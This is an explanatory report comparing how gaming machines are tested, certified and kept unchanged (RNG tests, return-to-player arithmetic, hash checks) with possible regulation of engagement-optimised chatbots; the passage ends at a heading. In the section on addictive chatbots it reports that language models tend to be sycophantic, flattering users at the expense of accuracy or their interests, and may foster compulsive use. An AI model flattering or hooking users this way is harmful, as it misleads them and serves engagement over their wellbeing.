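# Lessons from gaming machine certification for regulating engagement-optimised AI systems

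## What is a certified gaming machine, and why compare a chatbot with one?

A gaming machine is a slot machine or similar electronic device that takes a bet and decides the result by chance, sometimes with some skill involved. Its operator earns more the longer and faster people play. Players cannot see how the machine produces its results, so governments that permit these machines generally want them checked first. A testing laboratory certifies that a machine meets technical standards, and a regulator then approves it for play. Nevada adopted the core of its current approval rules in 1989.

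Conversational AI systems, commonly called chatbots, are built on language models and talk with people. People don't place bets with chatbots, but many chatbot makers depend on people coming back. This gives those makers a reason to practise engagement optimisation, which means training, selecting or designing a product to raise measures of use such as session length, messages sent or return visits. Whether the checks on gaming machines could work for such a product depends on how similar the two are, and judging that requires knowing what a gaming machine does.

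### One spin, from stake to payout

The Nevada Legislature's *NRS 463.0191* defines a slot machine as a device that a person pays to play and that may, through chance, skill or both, entitle that person to cash or something else of value. Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, a video slot from Ontario's casinos, is a convenient example because two Canadian researchers, Harrigan and Dixon, obtained the manufacturer's design documents through a freedom-of-information request. They published the game's arithmetic in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*.

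Suppose a player stakes one credit, worth five cents, on a single line and presses the button. A random number generator (RNG), the hardware or software that produces unpredictable numbers, supplies one number for each of the five reels. The reels exist only in software, as lists of 47, 46, 48, 50 and 50 symbols. Each number selects a position on its reel's list, a step engineers call mapping. The program then compares the line of symbols with the paytable, which lists the winning combinations and their prizes. Two wild symbols at the start of the line pay 5 credits, and five wild symbols pay 10,000. The reels on the screen then spin and stop on the result the program has already determined.

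Anyone who has the lists can work out the odds. The five reels can combine in 47 × 46 × 48 × 50 × 50 = 259,440,000 ways. The wild symbol appears 2, 2, 1, 4 and 2 times on them, so 2 × 2 × 1 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations win the top prize, about one in 8.1 million. At those odds, a prize of 10,000 credits returns roughly 0.12% of what players stake. The sum of these percentages for all the prizes is the return to player (RTP), the share of all money staked that the game pays back on average over very many plays. The operator keeps the rest, called the hold. A document called the PAR sheet sets out the symbols, probabilities and prizes.

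Players can't tell a machine's odds by looking at it. Ontario had approved several versions of Lobstermania, with returns from 85% to 96.2%, and the designers varied the return by changing how often the ordinary symbols occur on the reels. A player who starts with $10 and bets $1 a spin gets 263 spins on average from the version with the highest return and 67 from the one with the lowest, though the machines look identical. On machines with physical reels, the mapping from software stops to physical stops can make the odds differ even more from what the player sees. A physical reel usually has 22 stops, which would allow 10,648 combinations on three reels. Double Diamond Deluxe, another of the Ontario games, uses 72 stops per reel in software and so has 373,248 combinations.

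The return is a long-run average. Britain's Gambling Commission explains in *Return to player* that a player at a machine marked 85% should not expect 85 pence back for each pound staked in a session. On random machines, the average takes roughly 100,000 games or more to emerge, depending on the category. Britain also allows "compensated" machines, which vary the chance of a prize according to earlier results, and sets no minimum return. Nevada requires a return of at least 75% on every available wager and forbids machines from changing any function in response to the share of stakes they have actually kept.

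Nevada's regulators call the software behind a spin the "control program". The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) defines it to include the RNG, the mapping, the evaluation of the symbols, the payment and the machine's accounts. The definition excludes graphics, sound and animation unless the player needs them to understand the game.

### Who does what

The manufacturer designs the game, writes the control program and draws up the PAR sheet. In Nevada it needs a licence, and only a licensed manufacturer may apply for approval of a new device. The operator, usually a casino, has its own licence. It decides which approved games to put on the floor and may not offer an unapproved one outside an official field test.

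The testing laboratory is a private company on the regulator's register. It examines the machine, including with statistical tests of the random number generator, and signs a statement under penalty of perjury that the machine meets the state's requirements. The Nevada Gaming Commission bars laboratories from having a financial interest in any manufacturer or operator and from helping to design games. The manufacturer or operator still pays the laboratory, and the two negotiate the fee.

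Nevada has two gaming regulators, the Gaming Control Board and the Gaming Commission. The Board's chair can approve a device or refer the application to the Board and then the Commission for a decision. The chair can also require working models for the Board's own laboratory to dismantle, and can order a casino trial of up to 180 days. Certification is a laboratory's finding that a machine meets the standards, while approval is the regulator's permission to offer it. Neither means that the machine has been found harmless. Regulation 14 says that approval "does not constitute certification of the device's safety". The regulation's list of definitions does not include safety, so the drafters may have had faulty wiring in mind as much as compulsive play, but approval does not assure players that a machine is safe in either sense.

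### What the machine earns

An operator's expected income from one player is a simple product:

stake × spins per hour × hours played × hold

At $1 a spin, 600 spins an hour and a hold of 8%, the player loses $48 an hour on average. At 300 spins an hour and the same hold, the loss falls to $24. Casino managers have long used this calculation. Writing as a senior executive of the Adelaide Casino, MacDonald (1996) calculated in *Gaming Machines* that a $1 machine with a 15% hold would produce a theoretical loss of $60 to $90 an hour at 400 to 600 games an hour.

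Harrigan and Dixon timed play and found about 600 spins an hour on reel machines and 1,200 on video slots. Players could stop the reels early on the video games, which cut a spin to about a second and a half. Someone who did that without pause would make 2,400 spins an hour and, at the stake and hold of the first example, lose $192.

*Nevada Gaming Win 2025*, a compilation of state data by the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reports that players at Nevada's larger venues staked about $150.3 billion on 126,040 machines in 2025. The operators kept 7.13% of it, $10.7 billion, or $232.89 per machine per day. At $1 a spin and 600 spins an hour, the average machine would be in play for a little under five and a half hours a day.

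Approval fixes only one term in the formula, the hold, and fixes it separately for each version of a game. The average hold across a state can still change. Bedigan reported in *The Independent* (*Are Vegas slot machines becoming ‘tighter’ with payouts*) that Nevada's has risen almost every year since 2004. Operators can raise the average by installing versions that return less, without altering any approved game, and players can raise it by moving to machines with a higher hold (in 2025, one-cent games held 9.09% and one-dollar games 6.37%). The minimum standards in Regulation 14 set no speed of play or session length, so the formula's speed and hours terms depend on how the manufacturer designs the game and how people play it.

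### Time on device

The best-known account of how gambling machines are designed is *Addiction by Design* (2012), by the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, which draws on fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas. Players described to Schüll a trancelike "machine zone" in which daily worries, other people and even bodily awareness fade away. In Schüll's account, addicted players want to keep playing more than they want to win. The industry sought the longest possible "time on device" through game mathematics, the ergonomics of the machines, player tracking and easy access to cash. An anonymous reader's summary of the book, published in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, adds that buttons and video screens made games three to four times faster than levers and physical reels had, that the company Bally aimed at 3.5 seconds a game, and that some gamblers disliked winning because it broke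 the rhythm.

Fieldwork of this kind is good evidence of what heavy players go through and what designers intend. It is weaker evidence of how much of an addiction comes from the machine rather than the person. The American Gaming Association, the casinos' trade body, has said the problem lies "within the individuals".

Schüll has since applied the account to phones. In Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026), an NPR report, Schüll names four features that slot machines share with social media, games and video apps: solitude, bottomlessness, speed and teasing (giving people almost what they want). The lawyer bringing a California case over harm to children made a similar comparison at trial, accusing Meta and Google of building "digital casinos". The companies lost and are appealing.

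Legal writers took up the idea some years earlier. The Next Web (2018) speculated about rules for apps, from a ban on bright red notifications to full disclosure of how an app holds attention. Langvardt (2019), in *Regulating Habit-Forming Technology*, argued that technology developers, "like slot machine designers", try to maximise time on device, and that a substantial minority of users develop problems similar to problem gambling. Langvardt proposed mild remedies, such as risk warnings and reports of the time a user has spent, according to The Regulatory Review's summary, *Put the Phone Down* (2019). The main legal obstacle Langvardt saw in the United States was that courts widely treat software as protected expression, unlike the contents of a cigarette packet. Lawrence (2023), in *Addiction and Liberty*, by contrast, used nicotine and the stimuli of a slot machine to challenge the assumption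 in American constitutional doctrine that nobody can invade another person's freedom of thought.

The anonymous reviewer of Schüll's book raised a good objection to this line of argument. Designers of fitness trackers and language courses also borrowed badges, levels and random rewards, but their products did not ruin large numbers of people. If the techniques alone caused the harm, these products should have caused it too. Something about the activity itself, or about the people it attracts, must also matter, so showing that a product is designed like a slot machine does not show that it causes similar harm.

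Discussion of addictive chatbots usually starts from Mahari and Pataranutaporn's *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’* (2024). They draw comparisons with social media, cigarettes and state lotteries, but do not mention slot machines. They argue that even TikTok can only serve what people have made, whereas a generative model can produce endless material to suit one user. The model also tends to be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, and a user who wants affection from it will phrase things in ways that elicit affection. They propose, among other things, a tax on engagement, safeguards built into the design, and tests of models with real and varied users, because they think the addictive quality arises from the interaction between system and person and would not show up in a fixed benchmark. The essay is a forecast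 and a research agenda, and they say the risks are not yet well understood.

### How a chatbot earns

No chatbot maker has an income formula as simple as the casino's. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the ChatGPT maker's sources of revenue: advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, and usage-based fees from developers. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee for as long as they stay, so an extra hour of conversation brings in no more money and raises the company's computing costs. Subscription income therefore depends on retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, such as a day or a month.

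Advertising is closer to the casino's business model. ChatGPT's advertisements reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. OpenAI now sells some of them by the click, which, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* points out, ties revenue to what users do. Even so, revenue does not scale with hours of use as it does in a casino. Digiday reported estimates from the analytics firm Apptopia that daily time per active user fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between early March and mid-May 2026, while the advertising business was getting under way.

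OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, though it does watch whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. Companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant, are a clearer example of engagement-optimised AI. According to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of such apps, their business model and design push users towards long, frequent and intimate interaction.

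### Likenesses and first differences

Gaming machines and chatbots both produce random output. A language model builds a reply by drawing each word or word fragment from a set of probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. In both cases, a company profits from how people behave with the product and can influence that behaviour. Users also cannot see how either product works. It took a legal request to obtain the PAR sheets from Ontario, and a person talking to a chatbot cannot inspect how the maker trained it or what measures the maker used to choose between versions.

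The first difference is what the user can lose. A gambler loses money, and it is easy to show that someone lost a fortune in an afternoon. The Next Web observed in 2018 that it is much harder to prove that long use of social media causes a mood disorder, and the same difficulty applies to chatbots. A regulator who wanted to limit a chatbot user's losses would first have to define them.

A chatbot also has no fixed set of outcomes. Harrigan and Dixon wrote a program that ran through all 259,440,000 possible results of a game. No one can do that for a conversation, because each reply depends on everything the user has typed so far. Gaming regulators allow machines to adapt a little, whereas a chatbot adapts with every message. In Nevada, a machine may use an identifier, a verifiable fact about a player such as spending or skill, to choose which games to offer.

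Chatbots also differ from gaming machines in that people use them to write, study and solve problems. In research on emotional use, OpenAI found that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. Mahari and Pataranutaporn give a different impression, since they analysed a million ChatGPT logs and found that sexual role-play ranked second among its uses. But role-play and emotional engagement are different measures, and neither result rules out ordinary practical use. This usefulness complicates any rule about retention. Gamblers who come back lose money on average, whereas people who come back to a chatbot may have found it helpful or may be unable to leave it alone. OpenAI takes return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", but compulsive use would also raise the number of visits.

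## How does a laboratory test a machine whose results are random?

A laboratory spends most of its effort on the source code, the random number generator and the arithmetic in the PAR sheet, which produce the game's results. It learns little from playing the game, because chance can make a fair machine pay nothing for an hour or a badly flawed one pay a jackpot on the first spin.

Laboratories work from written standards, many of which derive from those of Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private testing firm. GLI has tested machines since 1989 and published the first version of GLI-11, its standard for gaming devices, in 1999, according to the industry news site GGRAsia (2016). It compiled version 3.0 from the rules of regulators in Australia, New Zealand and the United States, including Nevada's (GLI, 2016). Any regulator may adopt the standard in whole or in part, as Maine did.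 Ten years later, GLI still lists version 3.0 as current.

Nevada and Ontario write their own standards. Nevada's main text for machines is Standard 1 of the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026). The Board rewrote it in February 2026, and it took effect on 13 March (Nevada Gaming Control Board, *Adoption of Technical Standard 1*, 2026). Revised standards for the systems behind the machines take effect on 13 December (Marquez, *Nevada regulators confirm sweeping revisions to technical standards will take effect*, 2026).

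### Reading the source code

The manufacturer gives the laboratory the complete source code. In Ontario, the *Gaming Device Control Programs* of the Alcohol and Gaming Commission (AGCO) requires reviewers to trace the path from the game's request for a random number to its result. In a game of pure chance, only that number may determine the result, and no routine may alter or bypass it. Reviewers also account for every other use of the generator, such as shuffling cards or picking a bonus prize, and search for cheat codes and hidden features.

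Reading the code can uncover faults that statistical tests would miss. Suppose a routine cancelled the top prize whenever the machine had already paid one that day. It would act so rarely that even a large sample of results might look normal, but a programmer reading the code could find it in minutes.

AGCO accepts a review by an accredited laboratory, or by a person or group that the supplier has authorised and that was not directly involved in developing the device. This wording could allow the supplier's own employees to do the review, which would make it less independent.

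The laboratory must also check that the code it has read is the code that will run. In an edition of its submission requirements that has since been replaced, GLI (2016) said that it compiles the source code itself and calculates a checksum, a short value that changes if the file changes. If the checksum matches that of the manufacturer's program, the two programs are the same. Regulators use similar signatures to check machines on the casino floor. GLI's conclusion about a generator covers only the version identified this way. The manufacturer must resubmit the generator if it changes the code, moves it to a different processor or uses it to produce numbers outside the range GLI tested.

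Online games run on the operator's servers, so the laboratory needs access to a comparable system. In a July 2026 draft of its standard for such games, GLI (2026) expects companies to provide the source code and a test environment equivalent to the one customers use.

### Testing the random numbers

Next, the laboratory collects output from the generator, using a tool that draws numbers exactly as the live game does. For example, GLI would want a file of 51 million draws, or 255 million numbers, for a game that draws five numbers from 1 to 49. Some games need hundreds of millions of draws, which can take months to collect.

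The basic test is the chi-squared test, which compares how often each number came up with how often it should have:

χ² = sum over all numbers of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

If a laboratory makes 10,000 draws for a reel with 50 equally likely positions, each position should come up about 200 times. A chi-squared test measures how far the counts depart from this by squaring each count's difference from 200, dividing by 200 and adding up the results. For a sound generator, this total averages 49, and chance alone pushes it above 66.3 in 5% of samples and above 74.9 in 1%. A generator fails at "95% confidence" if its total exceeds 66.3, and at "99% confidence" if it exceeds 74.9.

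Nevada requires random number generators to pass statistical tests at a 95% confidence level, while Indiana, according to Justia's *Indiana Administrative Code*, and a United States federal rule reproduced by FindLaw require 99%. For a given sample, the 99% level is more lenient because a generator's results have to differ more from the expected counts before it fails.

Sample size matters more than the choice between 95% and 99%. Suppose the position carrying the top prize came up 20% less often than it should, and the other 49 positions shared the difference. Over 10,000 draws, the average total would rise only from 49 to 57, and the faulty generator would usually pass at either level. Over a million draws, the average would be about 865, and the generator would fail at both levels.

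A sequence can have the correct frequencies and still be predictable. A generator that repeatedly counted from 1 to 50 would score zero on the chi-squared test, a perfect result, although anyone could predict the next number. The federal rule therefore also names tests of order. A runs test counts unbroken stretches of one kind of number, such as those above the midpoint, and checks whether there are too many or too few. A serial correlation test checks whether each number is related to the next, or to one a fixed distance later. In a random sequence of 10,000 numbers, that correlation should usually lie within 0.02 of zero. A separate Ontario standard, AGCO's *Software Random Number Generator*, lists both tests and a frequency test, at the 99% confidence level.

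Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. A random number generator with no fault would fail at least one of 20 independent tests at the 95% confidence level about 64% of the time. One failure is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and the sensible response is to test again with fresh data.

Nevada's rule for hardware generators, which take their randomness from a physical process, allows for chance failures. The machine must keep running a chi-squared test on its latest 10,000 results, but it is required to lock only after two failures in a row. If each test used fresh results, a sound generator would fail twice in a row by chance about once in every 4.2 million results.

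### Numbers that nobody can predict

A software generator starts from a number called a seed and calculates each new value from its current internal state. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so the output is not truly random. Even if the output passes every statistical test, someone who knows the method and has worked out the state can predict the next values and use them to steal from a casino.

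Nevada's older rules, which still apply to machines approved before 1 January 2027, make such an attack harder. The generator may not start from a fixed seed. It must also keep producing numbers, at least 100 times a second on average, so that the result depends on exactly when the player presses the button. The machine may not draw numbers in advance for later games.

Machines approved from that date must have a cryptographically secure generator. Among other things, the generator must satisfy the next-bit test, which requires that someone who has seen all the previous output have no practical way of guessing the next bit correctly appreciably more than half the time. It must also pass a recognised set of statistical tests, such as Diehard or the one published by the US standards agency NIST. Ontario acted earlier, requiring cryptographic strength in newly developed control programs submitted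 since July 2020. It also requires the generator to refresh its state periodically from an unpredictable outside source.

A laboratory cannot confirm unpredictability from a generator's output alone, because weak and strong generators may produce files that look equally random. Reviewers have to identify the algorithm in the source code, check that the programmers implemented it properly, and rely on what cryptographers know about the algorithm.

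### Calculating the return

The laboratory can calculate the return to player from the PAR sheet, without using any random numbers. GLI asks the manufacturer for the exact sequence of symbols on each reel and a list of the winning combinations, with their prizes and the number of ways each can occur. For poker games, where the player chooses which cards to keep, it asks for any calculation of the return under the best strategy.

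A small invented game shows the method. It has three identical reels with 20 positions each: one seven, three bars, six bells and ten blanks. The reels can stop in 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 ways, and a spin costs $1.

| Result | Ways it can occur | Prize | Total paid over all 8,000 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sevens | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | $800 | $800 |
| Three bars | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | $40 | $1,080 |
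| Three bells | 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 | $25 | $5,400 |
| Anything else | 7,756 | $0 | $0 |

If every result occurred once, players would stake $8,000 and receive $7,280, so the return is exactly 91%. Real games have more symbols and bonus rounds, but a computer can list their results in the same way, as one did for Lobstermania.

Nevada's 75% minimum depends on this kind of calculation, since the Nevada Gaming Commission requires the return to be a "mathematically demonstrable percentage". The minimum applies to each wager separately, so a high return on the largest wager cannot make up for a 70% return on the smallest.

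Players see little of this arithmetic. Nevada requires a machine to show the odds of its advertised top prize only when they are longer than 100 million to one. The odds of Lobstermania's top prize are about one in 8.1 million, so the machine would not have to show them.

### Why playing the game is a poor substitute

A laboratory could instead play the game many times and divide the money paid by the money staked. The accuracy of the answer depends on how widely the results of single spins vary, which statisticians measure by the standard deviation. For the invented game this is about $10, mostly because of the rare $800 prize. The typical error in an average of many spins, called the standard error, is:

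standard error = standard deviation of one spin ÷ √(number of spins)

For 10,000 spins, that is $10 ÷ 100, or 10 cents per dollar staked, so the measured return will typically be off by 10 percentage points. About two-thirds of such trials would put this 91% game between 81% and 101%, a range that includes both a low-paying machine and one that loses money for the casino. About 29% of the trials would contain no $800 prize, which alone lowers the measured return by ten points.

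Halving the error takes four times as many spins. To reduce the error to half a percentage point, the laboratory needs ($10 ÷ $0.005)² = 4 million spins. At 600 spins an hour, that is 278 days of continuous play, longer than the 180 days normally allowed for a field test in Nevada. The same arithmetic applies to anything a tester can only sample, including a chatbot's replies.

Simulation, in which a computer runs the game's software for millions of spins without a player, removes the delay. It can also estimate the return of a bonus round that has too many branches to list easily. But it is most useful as a check on the calculation, because the PAR sheet describes the game the manufacturer meant to build, and the program may differ. If 4 million simulated spins of the invented game returned 90.4%, the result would agree well with the calculated 91%. A result of 87% would be eight standard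 errors below the calculated return, and someone would have to find the mistake.

Counting each prize separately is more sensitive than measuring the overall return. Suppose a programmer replaced a blank on one reel with a seventh bell. In 10,000 spins, the expected number of three-bell wins would rise from 270 to 315, an increase nearly three times the usual variation of about 16. The overall return would rise by 11 percentage points, but with a standard error of 10, that increase would be hard to distinguish from luck.

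### Nevada's running check on skill games

The return is harder to calculate when a game involves skill, because it depends partly on how well people play. Nevada therefore also requires these machines to check their actual return in the casino. They must calculate it after every 10,000 games, separately for each set of prizes, and keep the last 50 readings. If three readings in a row differ from the theoretical return by more than 4 points, the machine must lock until someone resolves the problem.

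This check is useful only for some games. With 10,000 games of $1 each, the standard error in percentage points equals the standard deviation of one game in dollars. The table uses the usual bell-curve approximation for a machine that works correctly.

| Standard deviation of one $1 game | Standard error of a reading | Readings more than 4 points off | Average games before a false lock |
|---|---|---|---|
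| $1 | 1 point | 0.006% | practically never |
| $2 | 2 points | 4.6% | 111 million |
| $3 | 3 points | 18% | 2 million |
| $5 | 5 points | 42% | 210,000 |
| $10 | 10 points | 69% | 66,000 |

A game that pays double or nothing has a standard deviation of about $1. For this and other games with modest prizes, a lock is strong evidence that something is wrong. If a game with a standard deviation of $2 paid 8 points too little, its first three readings would lock it 93% of the time.

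With a standard deviation of $10, the check is close to useless. A sound machine would lock after its first three readings 33% of the time, and one that paid 8 percentage points too little would lock then 46% of the time. At the average Nevada machine's rate of play, roughly 3,300 one-dollar spins a day, the sound machine would lock about every three weeks.

The stored readings are more informative than the lock. Fifty of them cover 500,000 games, and their average has a standard error of 1.4 points even for the most volatile game in the table. An inspector who averaged the log could easily spot an 8-point shortfall, but Standard 1 does not require the machine to calculate this average.

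### How far a machine may adapt to its player

All these calculations assume that the odds stay the same whoever is playing and whatever happened before, so that someone who has lost for two hours has the same chance on the next spin as someone who has just sat down. Ontario's regulator, AGCO, explicitly requires this by prohibiting anything from influencing the random source or its output, such as the amount bet, the style of play or the play history.

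Nevada's rules have much the same effect. Only chance, the player's skill or both may determine the result, and every possible result must be available at the start of each play. Nevada and Ontario both ban changes based on the actual hold, so a machine that has paid out more than expected cannot worsen the player's odds to recover the money. The Board bars the words "due" and "overdue" where they would suggest that a result is more likely than it is.

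Britain's compensated machines vary their odds according to earlier results, so a prize really can be due. Ontario's play-history rule would exclude them. The sampling formula does not apply to them, because it assumes that each spin is independent. Because they correct their own payouts, they may settle near their intended return much sooner than random machines do.

Nevada allows more freedom in choosing which games a player sees. That choice may depend on an identifier, so two people at identical machines may see different menus. An identifier may be based on factors the Board lists, including how often a person visits, how much they bet, whether they belong to a loyalty scheme, how skilled they are and what they do on social media.

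The games on those menus can have different expected returns. One policy in the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technology Division Technical Policies* (2012) covered machines with bonuses or features that let players earn a status or rank, and required the expected return to be the same at every rank. The Board withdrew most of the 2012 policies in March 2026, including this one, and the new Standard 1 has no such clause. If a game's rules or odds change during a session, the standard now requires the machine to explain what changes and under what conditions. But neither Standard 1 nor the Commission's minimum standards for machines requires games selected by an identifier to have equal returns. As written, those rules could allow a casino to show its most frequent visitors a set of approved games that return less, as long as every wager returned at least 75%. This is a reading of the rules,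 not evidence that any casino does it.

Nevada requires the system to log each identifier it assigns, along with the time, the player's number if known, the type of identifier and the basis for assigning it. The machine must make a similar entry whenever it uses an identifier. The system must keep its log for at least 30 days, protect it from tampering and be able to export it in readable form. An investigator could use these records to find out why a machine treated someone as, say, a frequent visitor. But the required entries do not include the games the machine then offered, so the investigator would need other records to learn what difference the identifier made.

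Timing rules also restrict machines that receive their games from a central server. Such a machine may change its available games during play if the player asks, or after an event such as a certain number of games. A change that results from an identifier must wait until the machine has been idle with no credits for at least 30 seconds.

### What a pass proves

When a game of chance passes, the laboratory has good grounds to say that the game's odds match the PAR sheet and do not depend on who is playing. GLI does not claim much more than that. GLI-11's stated purposes include removing subjective criteria and testing only what affects a machine's credibility and integrity, from the point of view of both the player and whoever collects the revenue. GLI leaves public policy to each jurisdiction and, with specified exceptions, does not test for health or safety.

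A game can therefore pass every test described here and still be harmful. Two games with the same return and the same generator are equally fair in this sense, even if one plays three times as fast as the other.

Technical standards can nevertheless cover more than fairness. Regulators have made rules about near misses, and Nevada's Standard 1 has a few provisions on the pace of play. Automatic play must be off by default, and holding down a button must not start it. It must also leave the player a reasonable time between games to review the result or stop. Britain has gone further, with the Gambling Commission confirming new standards that require personal limits and real-time staff alerts for machines in physical venues (Evans, 2026, *Personal limits and real-time staff alerts to be mandatory*). A laboratory can verify that a limit stops play when it should, but researchers have to study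 players to find out whether the limit reduces harm.

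## How do regulators keep the machine in use the same as the one approved?

A laboratory's finding applies to one version of a game. Casinos may run that game for years, while their staff open and repair the machines and the manufacturer keeps writing new software. Nevada ties its approval to specific files and requires the machines to check them. Britain also compares the actual payouts of online games with the payouts their designers calculated.

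### From application to approval

Until 2026, Nevada's Gaming Control Board recommended whether to approve each new device, and the Gaming Commission made the final decision. A 2025 law, Assembly Bill 58, made it possible for the Board's chair to approve devices alone, and the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Nevada Gaming Commission Regulation 14* (2025) set out the change. The current chair, Mike Dreitzer, is a former casino equipment executive. He had already changed the Board's laboratory procedures to speed up approvals, according to The Nevada Independent's *New Nevada gaming board chairman knows the importance of getting technology OK'd*.

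The manufacturer applies using the chair's forms. Regulation 14 used to list what an application had to contain, including the source code, every image the machine displayed and a sworn explanation of how it worked. The 2026 revision deleted the list, so the chair now decides what to ask for. The Board also receives the testing laboratory's results, which must describe any problems the testers found, how they were resolved, and any changes the manufacturer failed to identify.

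The Board's own laboratory then evaluates the device and writes a report explaining how it operates. The report must not take a position on approval. The manufacturer has 15 business days to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the explanation is correct to the best of its knowledge, or to correct it and certify the corrected version. The regulator then has a sworn account of how the device works, and the chair can revoke the approval if the device turns out to work differently.

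The chair may also allow or require a field test, in which casino customers play the device for up to 180 days. The manufacturer may not modify it during the test without written permission, and neither the manufacturer nor the casino may play it. Under an alternative called New Innovation Beta, the test can last 270 days and begin earlier in the approval process, but the casino must tell customers that the product is not final. Either test can run 90 days longer while the application awaits a decision.

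When deciding whether to admit a device to New Innovation Beta, the chair considers whether the device determines and displays results accurately and handles payments correctly. The Nevada Gaming Commission does not require anyone to measure how long customers play or how much they lose during a field test. But the chair sets the terms of each test and could ask for such data.

To be approved, a device must meet every applicable standard that the chair has not waived, and the chair must consider whether approving it is consistent with state policy. A manufacturer or distributor that later learns that the device no longer complies must tell the Board in writing within three business days. This period starts only when the company learns of the problem, so a company that does not look for faults may have nothing to report. The testing laboratory must also report material problems immediately.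 If the chair revokes an approval, the manufacturer can appeal, but the revocation stays in force during the appeal.

### Checking the files with a hash

Approval would not be much use if someone could replace the software afterwards. Nevada guards against this with hashes, which are values that identify a file as a laboratory's checksum does. The method Nevada names, SHA-1, turns a file of any size into 160 bits, usually written as 40 characters. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 2fd4e1c6, but changing "dog" to "cog" produces a hash that begins de9f2c7f. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values, so two different programs will practically never have the same hash by accident.

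The testing laboratory calculates the hash of each file as it will appear once installed and includes the hashes in its results. It also attests that the source code it reviewed produced software materially identical to the production version. These steps link the reviewed code to the files in the casino.

The machine stores its own reference values securely. Whenever the power comes back on, the game resets or someone opens the door, it recalculates the hashes before loading the programs. Checking after the door opens makes sense because swapping the software often requires getting inside the cabinet. If a hash does not match its reference value, the machine must block play until the operator intervenes. It must also search its rewritable storage for programs or data that should not be there, since an extra file would not change the hashes of the approved files.

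An inspector can request a check at any time and choose whether it covers the control programs, the data and graphics, or both. The machine lists each control program under the name used in its approval, and the inspector compares the program's hash with the one on record. A program altered to evade this check could store the correct hash and display it on request. The Nevada Gaming Control Board therefore also requires a keyed version, HMAC SHA-1, which adds a secret or freshly chosen value, the key, to the calculation. If the inspector chooses a new key, the program cannot have stored the correct result in advance. The Board's earlier standard provided for the user to choose the key, but the current one requires HMAC SHA-1 without specifying who chooses it.

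In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI demonstrated a weakness in SHA-1 by creating two different files with the same hash. Their attack requires preparing both files together, so it would not help someone imitate an already approved program. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle submit one file for approval and ship the other, but a keyed check with a fresh key should tell them apart.

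A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since it was approved. If the laboratory missed a mistake in the approved program, every exact copy will contain that mistake and still pass the hash check.

### Games that run from a server

Some machines receive their games from a central server, so one altered file could affect a whole casino floor. The server must check its control programs at least once every 24 hours, refuse to run any that fail, and keep the results for at least 90 days. Full administrator access requires two people. A log records who adds, removes or alters a control program on the server, when, and why. The server checks each file before sending it, and the machine checks it again before using it.

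Nevada also limits when a machine may change its "active software", which includes the games a player can start immediately. Switching to a version with a different return counts as a change. The machine must have been idle for 30 seconds, whether the change is based on an identifier or made on the casino's own initiative. It must also be free of errors. The old rule required two minutes of idle time, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026).

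No change may interrupt a game in progress, and the idle period protects someone who is in the middle of playing. But it does little for the next customer, who may sit down half a minute later at a machine that looks the same and pays out less. Standard 1 allows this as long as both versions are approved.

### Which changes need permission

Only a licensed manufacturer may modify an approved device, and it needs the chair's written approval first. Regulation 14 defines a modification as a change that "affects the manner or mode of play", with several exceptions.

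| Change to an approved machine | Prior approval as a modification? |
|---|---|
| New version of the control program | Yes |
| New theoretical hold on an electronic machine | Usually |
| New theoretical hold on a mechanical machine that still meets the minimum standards | No |
| Replacing a part with another approved part | No |
| Graphics or sound that players need to understand the game | Yes |
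| Other graphics, sound and animation | No |

In an emergency, the chair can orally approve a change to stop cheating or a malfunction, but the manufacturer must file a written request within 15 days. If the chair decides that a modification is extensive enough, the manufacturer must apply for approval of a new device.

The last exception in the table covers much of what players see and hear. A manufacturer would not need the chair to review a longer fanfare for small prizes, coins pouring down the screen or new music before customers play the machine. The Commission still bans obscene themes and those based on products marketed mainly to people under 21, and a machine may not suggest that a win is overdue.

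It is less clear whether the definition covers changes in pace. Suppose a machine runs 600 games an hour, or one every six seconds, at $1 a game and an 8% hold. Cutting one second from the animation would allow 720 games an hour and raise the expected loss from $48 to $57.60 an hour. The designer might call this a change to the animation, but a regulator could reply that it affects the manner of play and therefore needs approval. The definition does not mention speed, so either reading is possible.

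A machine has to run hash checks on its graphics, including exempt artwork, as well as on its control programs, which makes it harder for a casino to install its own artwork. But the 2026 revision removed purely artistic graphics and sounds from the log of software changes that server-based systems must keep. A separate report on software changes may still include some of them. Without a complete record, a researcher studying whether a new soundtrack made people play longer could have trouble finding out when the casino installed it.

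Britain makes a similar distinction for online games. The Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) defines a major update as one that may affect fairness, and requires an approved laboratory to test it again. Rewriting how a game builds its lists of symbols is major, even if the rules stay the same and the only purpose is to make the software faster. New sound files or a different colour for a character's hat are minor. The company classifies its own updates in consultation with its laboratory, and an annual audit checks the classifications. Both regulators assume they can separate the software that decides a result from the software that presents it, which would be harder to do for updates to an AI model.

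### What "safety" means in Nevada's disclaimer

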